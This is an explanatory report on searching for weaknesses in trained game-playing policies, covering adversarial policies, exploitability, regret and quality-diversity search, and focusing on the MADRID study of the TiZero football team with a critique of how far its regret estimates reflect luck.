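# Finding many different weaknesses in trained multi-agent policies

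## Games, trained policies and two ways to search for weaknesses

Programs that learn by trial and error now beat the best human players at chess, Go and several video games. Their developers usually report average results, such as the share of matches won against other programs or people. But a program can win nearly every match and still lose badly to one unusual opponent, or misplay one kind of position no matter who it plays.

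The standard way to look for such gaps is to train a single opponent only to beat the program. The alternative is to collect many different failures and sort them by type. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) does this for a football-playing program with a method called MADRID. Both approaches use the same few ideas from game theory and machine learning.

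### Policies and zero-sum games

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it observes. In modern game-playing programs, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each available action. Developers train the network by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. After training, developers typically freeze the network, so other people can study a policy that no longer changes. The *target* is the trained policy whose weaknesses someone is trying to find (papers often call it the "victim").

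In a *zero-sum* game, such as chess or Go, the two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) classifies football as a *two-team zero-sum* game, in which all players on a team share one reward and the other team receives the negative of it. Each player therefore has to cooperate with some agents while competing with others. Teammates often run on the same network and differ only in what they observe. Samvelyan and Paglieri's group warn that with this kind of training, a team's coordination can become tuned to the situations it encountered in training, and its tactics to the opponents it faced there.

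How well a policy does depends on its opponent, so "strength" is hard to define. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, call a game transitive if its policies can be ranked so that higher-ranked ones beat lower-ranked ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard counterexample, no such ranking exists because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. This pattern is called *non-transitivity*.

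### Self-play and tree search

The easiest way to give a learning agent opponents is *self-play*, in which a policy trains against its current copy or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is then always about as good as the learner, so the games remain instructive throughout training. However, Samvelyan notes that training can cycle, with the agent forgetting how to beat versions of itself that it used to beat. Some developers therefore mix old versions into the pool of opponents.

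Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Real training runs have no such guarantee, so the policies they produce may not be robust. The agent meets opponents that resemble itself. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that this causes some blind spots in Go programs, because an opponent of identical strength and habits gives the learner little reason to explore.

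Go and chess programs add a second ingredient, *tree search*. The network in KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The program uses both to look ahead. It starts a tree that contains only the current position and then adds positions one at a time. For each addition it follows a path down the tree until the path reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the averages along the way. At its own turns it follows the move *c* with the largest value of

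V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move *c*, P(c) is the policy head's probability for that move, N(c) is the number of positions examined in that branch, N(x) is the number examined in the whole tree starting at the current position *x*, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good evaluations so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been explored little. At the opponent's turns, the program follows the move with the smallest value of V(c) minus the second term.

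Suppose the tree holds ten positions and α is 1. Move A has an average evaluation of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, and the search has examined six positions there, so A scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.81. Move B has an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4, but the search has examined only two positions there, so B scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 3/3 = 0.9. The next path goes through B because its score is higher.

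When the budget runs out, the program picks its move, favouring the branch where it has examined the most positions. The number of positions it examines before moving is its number of *visits*. With a single visit there is no search, and the move comes straight from the policy head. The number of visits matters when interpreting attack results, because the same network can play at very different strengths depending on it. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they studied plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans at 4,096 visits.

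### Best response, exploitability and regret

Hold one player's policy fixed. The *best response* to it is the policy that scores highest against it. *Exploitability* measures how much more than the game's fair value this best response wins. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a policy π as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the result under perfect play by both sides, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against it. In a game where the two seats differ, they average the shortfall over both.

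In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the fair value is 0, and a player who shows each hand a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. Suppose a player instead shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always shows paper beats rock (½), draws with paper and loses to scissors (¼), for an average gain of 0.25 per game. Always showing rock would gain 0 on average, and always showing scissors would lose 0.25. Always showing paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

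Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree to find a best response. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup>. For large games, researchers instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins. Since no opponent can do better than the best response, the result is a lower bound on the true exploitability. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

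Even an exact exploitability figure would leave out much about how well a policy plays. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game to its best response, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a far better player.

*Regret* is how much better an ideal player would have done in the target's place, in the same situation and against the same opponent. It differs from exploitability, which is measured by keeping the target fixed and finding its worst opponent. Against constant paper, the rock-heavy player averages −0.25, while a player who always shows scissors averages 1, so the regret is 1.25.

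Regret is meant to separate mistakes from hopeless situations. If a football match starts with an opposing striker alone in front of an empty goal, nearly any team concedes, so conceding is poor evidence of a flaw and the regret is close to zero. If a team concedes from a start where a competent team would usually have cleared the ball, the regret is high. Researchers call each starting situation a *level*.

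Ideal players are seldom available, so in practice regret has to be estimated. One method puts another policy, the *reference policy*, in the target's place and records how much better it does. The reference can't outperform an ideal player, so apart from chance variation the estimate can be too low but not too high. But Samvelyan warns that bad regret estimates can draw a search towards situations in which the agent was merely unlucky.

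### Training one opponent to win

Gleave and colleagues set out what has become the standard attack. They freeze the target, so it becomes part of the environment and the two-player game becomes a one-player learning problem. They then train one new policy, called an *adversarial policy*, by ordinary reinforcement learning and report its win rate. The reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The attacker can observe the target's actions but not the inside of its network, and it can make only the game's ordinary moves. In one of their simulated contests, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Training it took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the target.

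Such a search moves towards the attack with the highest gain, so it can miss smaller weaknesses. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock 50% of the time, scissors 30% and paper 20%. Constant paper gains 0.2 per game against this player, and constant rock gains 0.1 because the player shows scissors more often than paper. A perfect search returns constant paper every time, so repeating it never reveals the weakness to constant rock. If the player responds by cutting rock to 40% and raising scissors to 40%, constant paper gains nothing, but the gain from constant rock doubles to 0.2.

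Training involves a lot of randomness, but repeated attacks can still find the same few weaknesses. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts attacked the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In 20 separate runs, each from a different random start, they trained a forward to score. Nine runs ended in a snapshot from the left of the goal and the other eleven in a backhand from the right.

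They then trained forwards one after another, changing the reward each time so that a goal earned nothing if an earlier forward had used the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and produced both of the old patterns and eight more. The reward forced the ten to differ, so the count is weak evidence of how many separate flaws the goalkeeper has. Better evidence comes from the method's first use, in which six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found by hand.

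### Collecting many failures

The NHL method adds one strategy at a time and trains a complete new agent for each, whereas *quality-diversity search* builds the whole collection at once. It looks for many solutions that each score well and differ from one another in features the user has chosen. The best-known version is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced it as a general tool for design problems, such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The user supplies a way to score solutions and a set of features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells, called the *archive*, and each cell holds at most one solution. The search then runs as follows.

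1. Generate some solutions at random and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution.
3. Mutate the copy, that is, change it slightly at random.
4. Evaluate the mutated copy to get its score and its features.
5. Find the cell that matches those features.
6. If the cell is empty, store the new solution there. If it is occupied, keep whichever of the two scores higher.

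Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the computing budget runs out.

This becomes a search for weaknesses if each "solution" is a situation in which the target fails. In a made-up example with four cells, each solution is a starting position in football, the features are which half of the pitch the ball is in and which side it is on, and the score is the share of ten trials in which the target concedes a goal.

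| Step | Own half, left | Own half, right | Opponent's half, left | Opponent's half, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random starts | 0.2 | empty | empty | 0.1 |
| Mutate the 0.2 start; the ball crosses the halfway line; score 0.3 | 0.2 | empty | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| Mutate the 0.3 start; the ball stays in the same cell; score 0.2, so discard it | 0.2 | empty | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mutate the 0.1 start; the ball lands in the own half, right; score 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
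| Mutate the 0.6 start; the ball lands in the own half, left; score 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A search for the highest failure rate alone would report only the start that scores 0.7. The archive also shows that the right side is nearly as bad. The 0.7 start descends, through the 0.6 start, from the least promising entry in the grid. A search that kept only its best finds would have discarded that entry. Mouret and Clune traced ancestry in their own experiments and found that good solutions often had ancestors in quite different regions of the grid.

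They also compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary search on a small neural-network problem, running each 20 times with equal budgets. MAP-Elites filled more cells, as expected, and its best solution was also better. They called these data preliminary, and a search that directly pursues high scores tends to get stuck on this problem, so MAP-Elites may not find the better solution on every problem.

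An empty cell in an archive may mean that no such solution exists, or only that the search failed to find it. The archive distinguishes solutions only by the features that define its cells, and each cell keeps one entry. Two quite different failures with the ball in the same part of the pitch therefore compete for the same cell, and one is discarded.

Physical position is only one choice of feature. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, search for scenes that cause failures in robot controllers, which act on camera images and written instructions. They vary 25 numbers, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, but sort the scenes by the activity inside the controller's network as the task begins. If the controller fails all four trials of a scene, the scene scores zero, because the task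 may have become impossible. After retraining on their own successes in the collected scenes, the controllers handled unfamiliar difficult scenes better than after the same retraining on scenes from random variation or from a search for failure rate alone.

That result concerns robots and one use of a collection of exploits, which is repairing the policy. For agents that play against others, there is also the wider question of what can be learned from a collection of different exploits but not from a single winning opponent. One such opponent is enough to prove that the target can be beaten and to put a lower bound on how badly. A collection might also show where the failures lie and whether fixing one leaves the others in place. To show this, the exploits must differ in cause as well as appearance, since ten shots from ten spots on the ice could all score because of the same slow step by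 the goalkeeper.

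## How the search for bad football situations works

MADRID collects starting positions from which a strong football team does worse than it could. The team is TiZero, in which one neural network controls ten players, and it plays in Google Research Football, an open-source simulator.

### The simulator

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes a physics-based 3D game that follows the usual rules, including offside, fouls, corners and cards. A full match has 11 players on each side and lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps per second. Both teams have the same set of players, so neither starts with faster or more accurate ones. By default the simulator adds randomness, so the same shot from the same spot may go in one time and miss the next.

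At each step a player chooses one of 19 actions, eight of which are directions of movement. The player can also make a short, long or high pass, shoot, slide in for a tackle, start or stop dribbling, start or stop sprinting, stop moving, or do nothing. Movement and sprinting continue until the player chooses the matching stop action.

The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The simulator also includes a rule-based team, or bot, with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that controls how fast it reacts and makes decisions.

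Kurach and colleagues tested learning programs that controlled one player at a time while simple rules moved the teammates. According to *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), researchers have since paid more attention to versions with several learning agents. TiZero and MADRID use the full multi-agent version, in which ten agents on each side each control one outfield player and the game controls the goalkeepers.

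### How TiZero learned to play

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained its team from scratch, without imitating recordings of other players. All ten players use the same network, which receives the player's number as an input so that players can still behave differently. At each step it also receives 268 numbers describing the player, the ball, the teammates, the opponents and the state of the match. The simulator supplies 115 numbers by default, and the developers added features such as flags for teammates who may be offside. A memory layer carries information over from earlier steps. The network outputs a probability for each of the 19 actions, and the program sets this to zero for actions that make no sense at the time, such as a slide tackle when a teammate has the ball.

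A beginner team almost never scores in a full match, so it learns very little from a reward for goals alone. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a *curriculum*, a sequence of ten stages from easy to hard. In the first stage, the team starts close to the opponents' goal, with the ball nearby, against slow players who tire quickly. Once the team does well enough, the next stage moves the start further back and strengthens the opposition. In the last stage, it faces a complete team. Lin and colleagues also added small rewards for keeping the ball and for passes that lead to a goal, and small penalties for bunching together or leaving the pitch.

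After the curriculum, TiZero trained by self-play against a growing pool of its own earlier versions, alternating between two steps. In one step, it played its most recent saved version 80% of the time and older ones 20% of the time, until it won 80% of its matches against the most recent version. In the other, it played the whole pool, and the program chose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is TiZero's chance of beating that opponent. An opponent that TiZero beat 50% of the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. When its average win rate against the pool passed 80%, the current version joined the pool and the cycle restarted.

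Training TiZero took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. In its developers' comparison with six other systems, TiZero won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. The next best system, TiKick, won 54%.

Much of the effort in this training went into varying the opponents. The starting positions varied through the ten hand-made stages and, more simply, by having all players act at random for a while before some training episodes. MADRID searches through starting positions instead of varying the opponent.

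### Levels and the archive

A level in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the x and y coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals. To make a random level, the program draws every x coordinate (along the length of the pitch) between −0.9 and 0.9 and every y coordinate (across its width) between −0.4 and 0.4. The resulting positions often look nothing like those in a real match.

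Play then continues from that position for at most 128 steps, or just under 13 seconds, and stops early if either side scores. The offside rule applies, and play goes on if possession changes or the ball leaves the pitch. With so little time, a goal is probably related to the starting position. The drawback is that an attack that needs 20 seconds counts the same as no attack.

The archive divides the pitch into 160 equal cells and sorts levels by where the ball starts. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the ball's position because it covers both attack and defence at either end of the pitch. The other 40 coordinates don't affect which cell a level goes in, so a level with a packed defence can displace one with no defenders at all.

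The archive has one more axis, for the reference policy that took TiZero's place. With 51 reference policies, it can hold 160 × 51 = 8,160 levels. Each entry contains a complete arrangement of players and an estimate of how much better a particular reference policy did than TiZero from that arrangement.

### The regret formula

Write π<sub>T</sub> for TiZero, π<sub>R</sub> for the reference policy and θ for the level. The estimate is

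regret(θ) = V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>R</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>) − V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>T</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>).

V is 1 if the team named first scores, −1 if the other team scores, and 0 if neither does. The first term comes from *cross-play*, a match between two different policies, and the second from self-play. TiZero is the opponent in both, so they differ only in which policy plays for the first team.

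Since the simulator is random, one match from a level means little. Samvelyan and colleagues repeat the comparison four times and take the average.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of its four matches on a level and the fourth ends without a goal, for an average of 0.75. TiZero then plays for the same team from the same position. It concedes in one match and the other three end without a goal, for an average of −0.25. The regret estimate is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.0. If the best level so far for this reference policy and this part of the pitch has an estimate of 0.75, the new level replaces it.

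A single repeat can end in nine ways:

| | TiZero scores | No goal with TiZero | TiZero concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference scores** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **No goal with reference** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reference concedes** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A repeat can reach 1 if the reference policy scores from a position where TiZero fails to, or if it avoids conceding from a position where TiZero concedes. It reaches 2 only if the reference policy scores and TiZero concedes from the same start.

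Averaging the repeats hides how much their results vary. An estimate of 1.0 could come from four repeats that each scored 1, or from two that scored 2 and two that scored 0. The first level exposes a weakness fairly reliably, whereas the second produces a severe failure half the time and nothing otherwise. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual results or watching the matches.

### Why the search does not just count goals conceded

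Random placement produces many hopeless positions, and a search for conceded goals would fill the archive with them. If the reference policy also concedes from such a position, the estimated regret is −1 − (−1) = 0.

The estimate is also 0 when a level is so easy that any team would score from it, because the reference policy and TiZero both get 1. The number of goals that a reference policy scores against TiZero would also be a poor guide, because many of them could be tap-ins that TiZero would have scored too.

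Samvelyan gives the same reason for using regret to choose training levels. An agent learns little from a level that it already handles or from one that nobody could handle, and both have low regret. Comparing two agents on the same level to estimate regret is older than MADRID. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a training method that does this and rewards a level-building program for levels that are difficult but solvable. The level builder and both agents all learn in that method, whereas MADRID keeps every policy frozen and changes only the levels.

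Regret is also related to exploitability. From a symmetrical kick-off, the self-play term would average zero, so regret would equal the amount by which one particular opponent beats TiZero.

### Why weak reference policies can still help

Samvelyan and colleagues use 48 TiZero checkpoints and the simulator's bot as stand-ins for a perfect team. The checkpoints are copies of TiZero's network saved at different points in its training, and the bot is used at its easy, medium and hard settings (0.05, 0.5 and 0.95).

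Most of these would be poor choices for beating TiZero over a full match, but a reference policy only has to do better from one position for 13 seconds. Imagine an early checkpoint that usually loses to the finished TiZero. From one level near the goal, it scores in two of four repeats, while TiZero, starting from the same level, never scores. Neither concedes, so the estimate is 0.5. The checkpoint's bad record elsewhere doesn't matter, because it has shown that a goal was possible from there. If anything, success by a weak team is stronger evidence of a flaw in TiZero, because it suggests that the position did not require brilliant play.

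Reference policies may also have different strengths, which is a reason to have many of them. A rule-based bot might pass sensibly in positions where none of the checkpoints do, even if it defends badly.

This approach can only expose mistakes that at least one reference policy avoids. The 48 checkpoints have the same network design as TiZero and come from the same training run. If TiZero learned a mistake in the first week of training and never unlearned it, nearly all the checkpoints would make it too, and only the three bots could reveal it. A cell with an estimate of zero is therefore poor evidence that TiZero plays well there.

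Repeating the search in this form requires the checkpoints, which one of TiZero's developers gave to Samvelyan and colleagues. An outsider with only the finished network would have to use the bots or train other teams.

### The search loop

Samvelyan and colleagues present MADRID as a version of MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune's archive-based search, with regret as the score. The search starts with random levels for every reference policy. At each step, it picks a level and its reference policy from the archive, then mutates the level by adding Gaussian noise, which shifts each coordinate separately by a random amount that is usually small and occasionally larger. It then plays the short matches to estimate the new level's regret. If the archive has no level for the ball's new cell and the same reference policy, the search stores the new one. Otherwise, it replaces the existing level only if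 the new level's estimated regret is higher.

The storing step in the paper's pseudocode mistakenly stores the feature vector, which contains only the ball's position, instead of the level. If the pseudocode were implemented as written, the archive would lose the positions of all 20 players, and the next round would have no full level to mutate. Samvelyan repeats the mistake in his thesis, although his general pseudocode for MAP-Elites there correctly stores the full solution.

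Mutation moves the ball as well as the players, so variants of a good level can spread to neighbouring cells. But a mutated level keeps its parent's reference policy, so a level found with the easy bot is never tried with a checkpoint. In effect, the archive holds 51 separate searches over the same grid. This makes it easy to see how much each reference policy can expose, but each search has to find the same weakness separately.

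### What CMA-ME adds

Plain MAP-Elites uses the same kind of noise throughout, so it keeps shifting players in every direction by similar amounts, no matter which shifts have worked before. For the football experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues used a version called CMA-ME, which adapts the noise during the search. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with an optimisation method called CMA-ES.

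CMA-ME generates new levels with several *emitters*, which take turns and share one archive. Each emitter has a centre, which is a point in the space of levels, and a covariance matrix. The matrix determines how far each coordinate tends to move from the centre and which coordinates tend to move together. The emitter draws a batch of levels around its centre, and the program evaluates them and offers them to the archive. The emitter then adjusts its centre and matrix so that the next batch resembles the levels that did best.

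TiZero's mistakes might, for example, get worse when the ball and the nearest defender both move towards the left touchline. Independent noise moves both of them left only some of the time. After a few levels with both shifted left have scored well, the covariance matrix links the two coordinates, and the emitter proposes joint shifts more often.

MADRID uses what Fontaine and colleagues call improvement emitters, which determine which levels "did best" by ranking them on what they contribute to the archive. Levels that fill an empty cell rank first, ordered by score. Levels that replace an existing entry rank next, ordered by how much they raise that cell's score. The emitter ignores levels that do neither.

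Suppose a batch contains four levels. Level A fills an empty cell with a regret of 0.25. Level B raises a cell's regret from 0.5 to 1.25, and level C raises another's from 1.0 to 1.5. Level D has a regret of 1.25, which only matches the level already in its cell. The emitter ranks them A, B, C and leaves out D. C comes third despite having the highest regret because the emitter ranks levels by how much they add to the archive. If no level in a batch improves the archive, the emitter stops searching that region and restarts from a randomly chosen archive entry.

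The evidence that this works better than plain MAP-Elites comes from other problems. Fontaine and colleagues compared CMA-ME with plain MAP-Elites on the digital card game Hearthstone, searching for strategies that differ in game length and in how many cards the player holds. Each method ran five times and tried 50,000 strategies per run. The best strategy from CMA-ME won 64% of its games, compared with 49% for plain MAP-Elites, and CMA-ME filled 29% of the archive's cells, compared with 21%. Samvelyan and colleagues did not make this comparison in football, so nobody knows how much of MADRID's performance depends on this choice.

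*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), which introduced a successor to CMA-ME, points out that CMA-ME does badly when all solutions have the same score, because it uses changes in the archive to decide where to search, and these run out. Football regret is not completely flat, but it is coarse. With four repeats, the average can only be a multiple of 0.25 between −2 and 2, so there are only 17 possible values. Many levels will tie, and a tie does not improve the archive. The successor might therefore have suited this problem better, though this is a guess.

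### Settings and cost

Samvelyan and colleagues took CMA-ME from pyribs, a free programming library for quality-diversity search. The library leaves the evaluation of solutions to the user (Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues, *pyribs*, 2023). In each iteration, the football program gets a batch of new levels from the library, plays the matches, and returns the regret estimates and ball positions. The library then updates the archive and the emitters.

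Each run used four emitters, an initial noise setting of 0.1, and 5,000 iterations. A shift of 0.1 is about an eighteenth of the length and an eighth of the width of the area where random levels place the players, so a typical mutation can move a defender from one side of an attacker to the other.

A run took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs, or roughly two and a half minutes per iteration. Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID fast because it trains no new opponent and needs no access to TiZero's network internals. But it simulates a lot of football, since every new level requires four short matches with the reference policy and four with TiZero alone. The researchers ran three random seeds for each of the 51 reference policies. If each of those 153 combinations was a separate run, as their description suggests, the search used about 13,000 CPU-days, compared with 36,000 for training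 TiZero.

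## What the football search found in TiZero, and how far its numbers can be trusted

TiZero was the leading program for full 11-a-side matches in the simulator when Samvelyan and colleagues published their study in 2024. They found positions all over the pitch from which it did worse than policies it would normally beat, and they identified eleven kinds of mistake by watching the matches. The videos are good evidence for several of these. The regret estimates are harder to interpret, because the search kept the highest of many noisy estimates and they do not report playing again from the stored positions.

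### What reusing stored levels added

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One drew random levels and stored none of them. The other also drew random levels, but it kept the best one for each cell of an archive like MADRID's and never mutated the stored levels.

With plain random sampling, the average regret estimate was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero did a little better than the reference policies from a typical random position. Strange positions alone therefore did not make it look weak. The archive of fresh levels kept up with MADRID at first and then fell behind. Samvelyan and colleagues plot this gap but don't give a number for it in the text.

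Early in a search, most cells are empty or hold poor levels, so many random levels improve the archive. Later, a new level has to beat the best one found so far for its cell, and one with 42 random coordinates rarely does. MADRID instead mutates levels that have already produced a high regret estimate.

Mutation is useful only if similar levels tend to have similar regret. Suppose TiZero fails to score from some position because its striker shoots from too narrow an angle. Moving a distant midfielder by a few metres won't change that, so many mutated versions of the level will share the weakness, and a few will make it worse. If the level's high regret estimate had been a fluke, its mutated versions would have no higher regret than other levels. MADRID's lead therefore suggests that it found groups of related levels. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from mutation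 and how much from CMA-ME's adaptive noise, because the archive of fresh levels used neither.

### How often the reference policies did better

In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. In most of the remaining cases neither side scored, which Samvelyan attributes in his thesis to the simulator's randomness.

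Scoring in 70% of 13-second spells is remarkable. TiZero averaged 3.42 goals per match, or about 0.15 per 128 steps, in the matches Lin and colleagues used to compare it with other systems. But the 70% figure includes goals that TiZero might have scored too.

The "nominally weaker" policies also vary widely in strength. Lin and colleagues tracked TiZero's strength during training with a rating based on match results, which levelled off towards the end. The last checkpoints are therefore probably about as good as the finished team, and may well do better from some positions.

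MADRID found high-regret levels in every part of the pitch. In the levels with the highest regret, the ball tended to be near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. Goals are easier to score there, whereas an equally bad decision in midfield may have no effect within 13 seconds.

One level reached an estimate of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. With four repeats, this means either that the reference policy scored in all four of its matches and TiZero conceded in three of its own, or that the reference policy scored in three and TiZero conceded in all four. In both cases, the remaining match was goalless.

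As reference policies, later checkpoints exposed larger regret than earlier ones, and the three bots did about as well as checkpoints from the middle of training. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that stronger reference policies can reveal more severe weaknesses. This is plausible because a better team can score from chances that both TiZero and a weaker reference team would miss.

### Eleven kinds of mistake

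To find out what was going wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues looked at the highest-ranking levels across all reference policies and named the behaviour they saw. The search had no categories for behaviour, so the count of eleven categories depends on how the researchers chose to divide what they watched.

| Mistake | What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Offside pass | Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside | Ran towards goal with the ball and scored |
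| Own goal | Shot into its own net | Counterattacked, often scoring |
| Slow-running opponent | Failed to stop a slow attacker with three defenders | Walked past the defenders and scored |
| Poor shooting position | Shot from a narrow angle, and the goalkeeper blocked it | Moved to a better position and scored |
| No pass to a better-placed teammate | Ran towards goal and shot, and the goalkeeper blocked it | Passed to the teammate, who scored |
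| Shooting while sprinting | Shot at full speed, and the goalkeeper blocked it | Shot without sprinting and scored |
| Aimless running | Ran back and forth with the ball | Attacked the goal |
| Poor defending | Left an attacker room to shoot | Closed the attacker down |
| Team running the wrong way | Ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal | Moved the attacker to a better position, often scoring |
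| Hesitation | Waited until the goalkeeper could take the ball | Shot at once and scored |
| Missed chance | Ran away from a ball it could have reached before the goalkeeper | Reached the ball first and scored |

Two of these mistakes happen because TiZero's players never stop sprinting. In attack, this makes them miss easy shots. In defence, they try to block the player with the ball instead of tackling, and an attacker who moves slowly and changes direction can get past them. Teaching TiZero when to stop sprinting might fix the first mistake and reduce the second.

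The slow-running attacker also shows that one level can expose weaknesses in both how TiZero defends and how it attacks. The estimate is high only if TiZero's defenders let the slow attacker through and its own attackers miss the same opportunity when they play from that position.

The offside passes are odd because TiZero's input includes flags for teammates who may be offside. A player is offside when it is in the opponents' half and closer to their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, and a pass to such a player gives the other team a free kick. Random placement may make offside passes more common than in a match, because it can put several attackers behind the defence from the first step.

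TiZero's reluctance to pass to better-placed teammates is hard to guess from its match statistics, which don't measure whether it passes at the right moment. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it made 19.2 passes per match and completed 73% of them, while the simulator's hard bot made 11.5 and completed 66%. Yet in MADRID's levels, even the easy bot passed to a better-placed teammate where TiZero ran on and shot.

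When the whole team runs the wrong way, a single attacker is left near the opponents' goal without support and usually fails to score. All ten players share one network, which might explain why they make the mistake together. If the network misjudges the situation for one player, it may well do so for the others. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test this, and they do not explain the own goals either.

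Some of these mistakes are obvious from a single match, such as shooting into one's own net or passing to a teammate who is clearly offside. A clip of a saved shot from a narrow angle is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because such shots sometimes go in and shots from better positions sometimes miss. Single clips of hesitation or of shooting while sprinting are weak evidence too, and scoring rates over many attempts would be good evidence.

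Samvelyan and colleagues also don't report how many levels show each mistake. They note only that hesitation was the most common one in the levels found with the bots. The own goals TiZero scored could be a regular response to certain positions or could happen once in many replays.

### How much of the regret could be luck

Each regret estimate averages only four comparisons, and the archive keeps the highest estimate in each cell. The search never replays a stored level, so an estimate that is high by chance stays in the archive until a higher one replaces it. Even if TiZero had no weaknesses, the archive would gradually fill with positive estimates.

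An example made up for this report, using assumed scoring rates and not data from the MADRID study, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero are equally good from every level, so the true regret is always zero. In each match, the first team has a 20% chance of scoring and a 20% chance of conceding, and there is a 60% chance that neither side scores.

1. One match is worth 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
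2. A comparison subtracts the result of one match from that of another. The variances of independent results add up, so the difference has a variance of 0.8.
3. Averaging four comparisons reduces the variance to 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, which is a standard deviation of about 0.45.
4. A run has 5,000 iterations and 160 cells. If each iteration tries one level and the levels spread evenly, each cell gets about 31 tries.
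5. The highest of 31 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.06 × 0.45 ≈ 0.9.

The average regret in the archive would thus be about 0.9 even for a team with no weaknesses relative to the reference policy. Regret would be 1.0 or more in about half the cells and positive in practically all of them. The finding that a reference policy did better in 90% of levels is therefore weak evidence on its own.

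Luck could also explain the level with an estimate of 1.75. Under the same assumptions, an archive with 5,000 tries has about a one in four chance of containing at least one estimate that high. There were apparently 153 runs, so luck alone could have produced dozens of such estimates.

The true number of tries per cell was probably higher than 31. The search used the pyribs library, which, according to its documentation, takes new solutions from every emitter at each iteration. With four emitters, that would give at least 125 tries per cell and raise the average maximum to about 1.1. But goals are rarer when the ball starts far from either goal. If each side scored only 5% of the time, 31 tries would give an average maximum of about 0.5.

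Luck could also help explain why later checkpoints exposed larger regret. An early checkpoint plays worse than TiZero from most levels, so its true regret there is negative, and luck has to make up that deficit before the estimate becomes positive. A late checkpoint's true regret is about zero, so its highest estimates would tend to be larger even if it revealed no additional mistakes.

The best statistical evidence that luck doesn't fully explain MADRID's results is its comparison with an archive of fresh random levels. That archive also kept the highest estimate in each cell, so it benefited from luck too, but it ended up behind MADRID. If all levels had zero true regret and the same amount of noise, mutating the lucky ones would have given MADRID no advantage.

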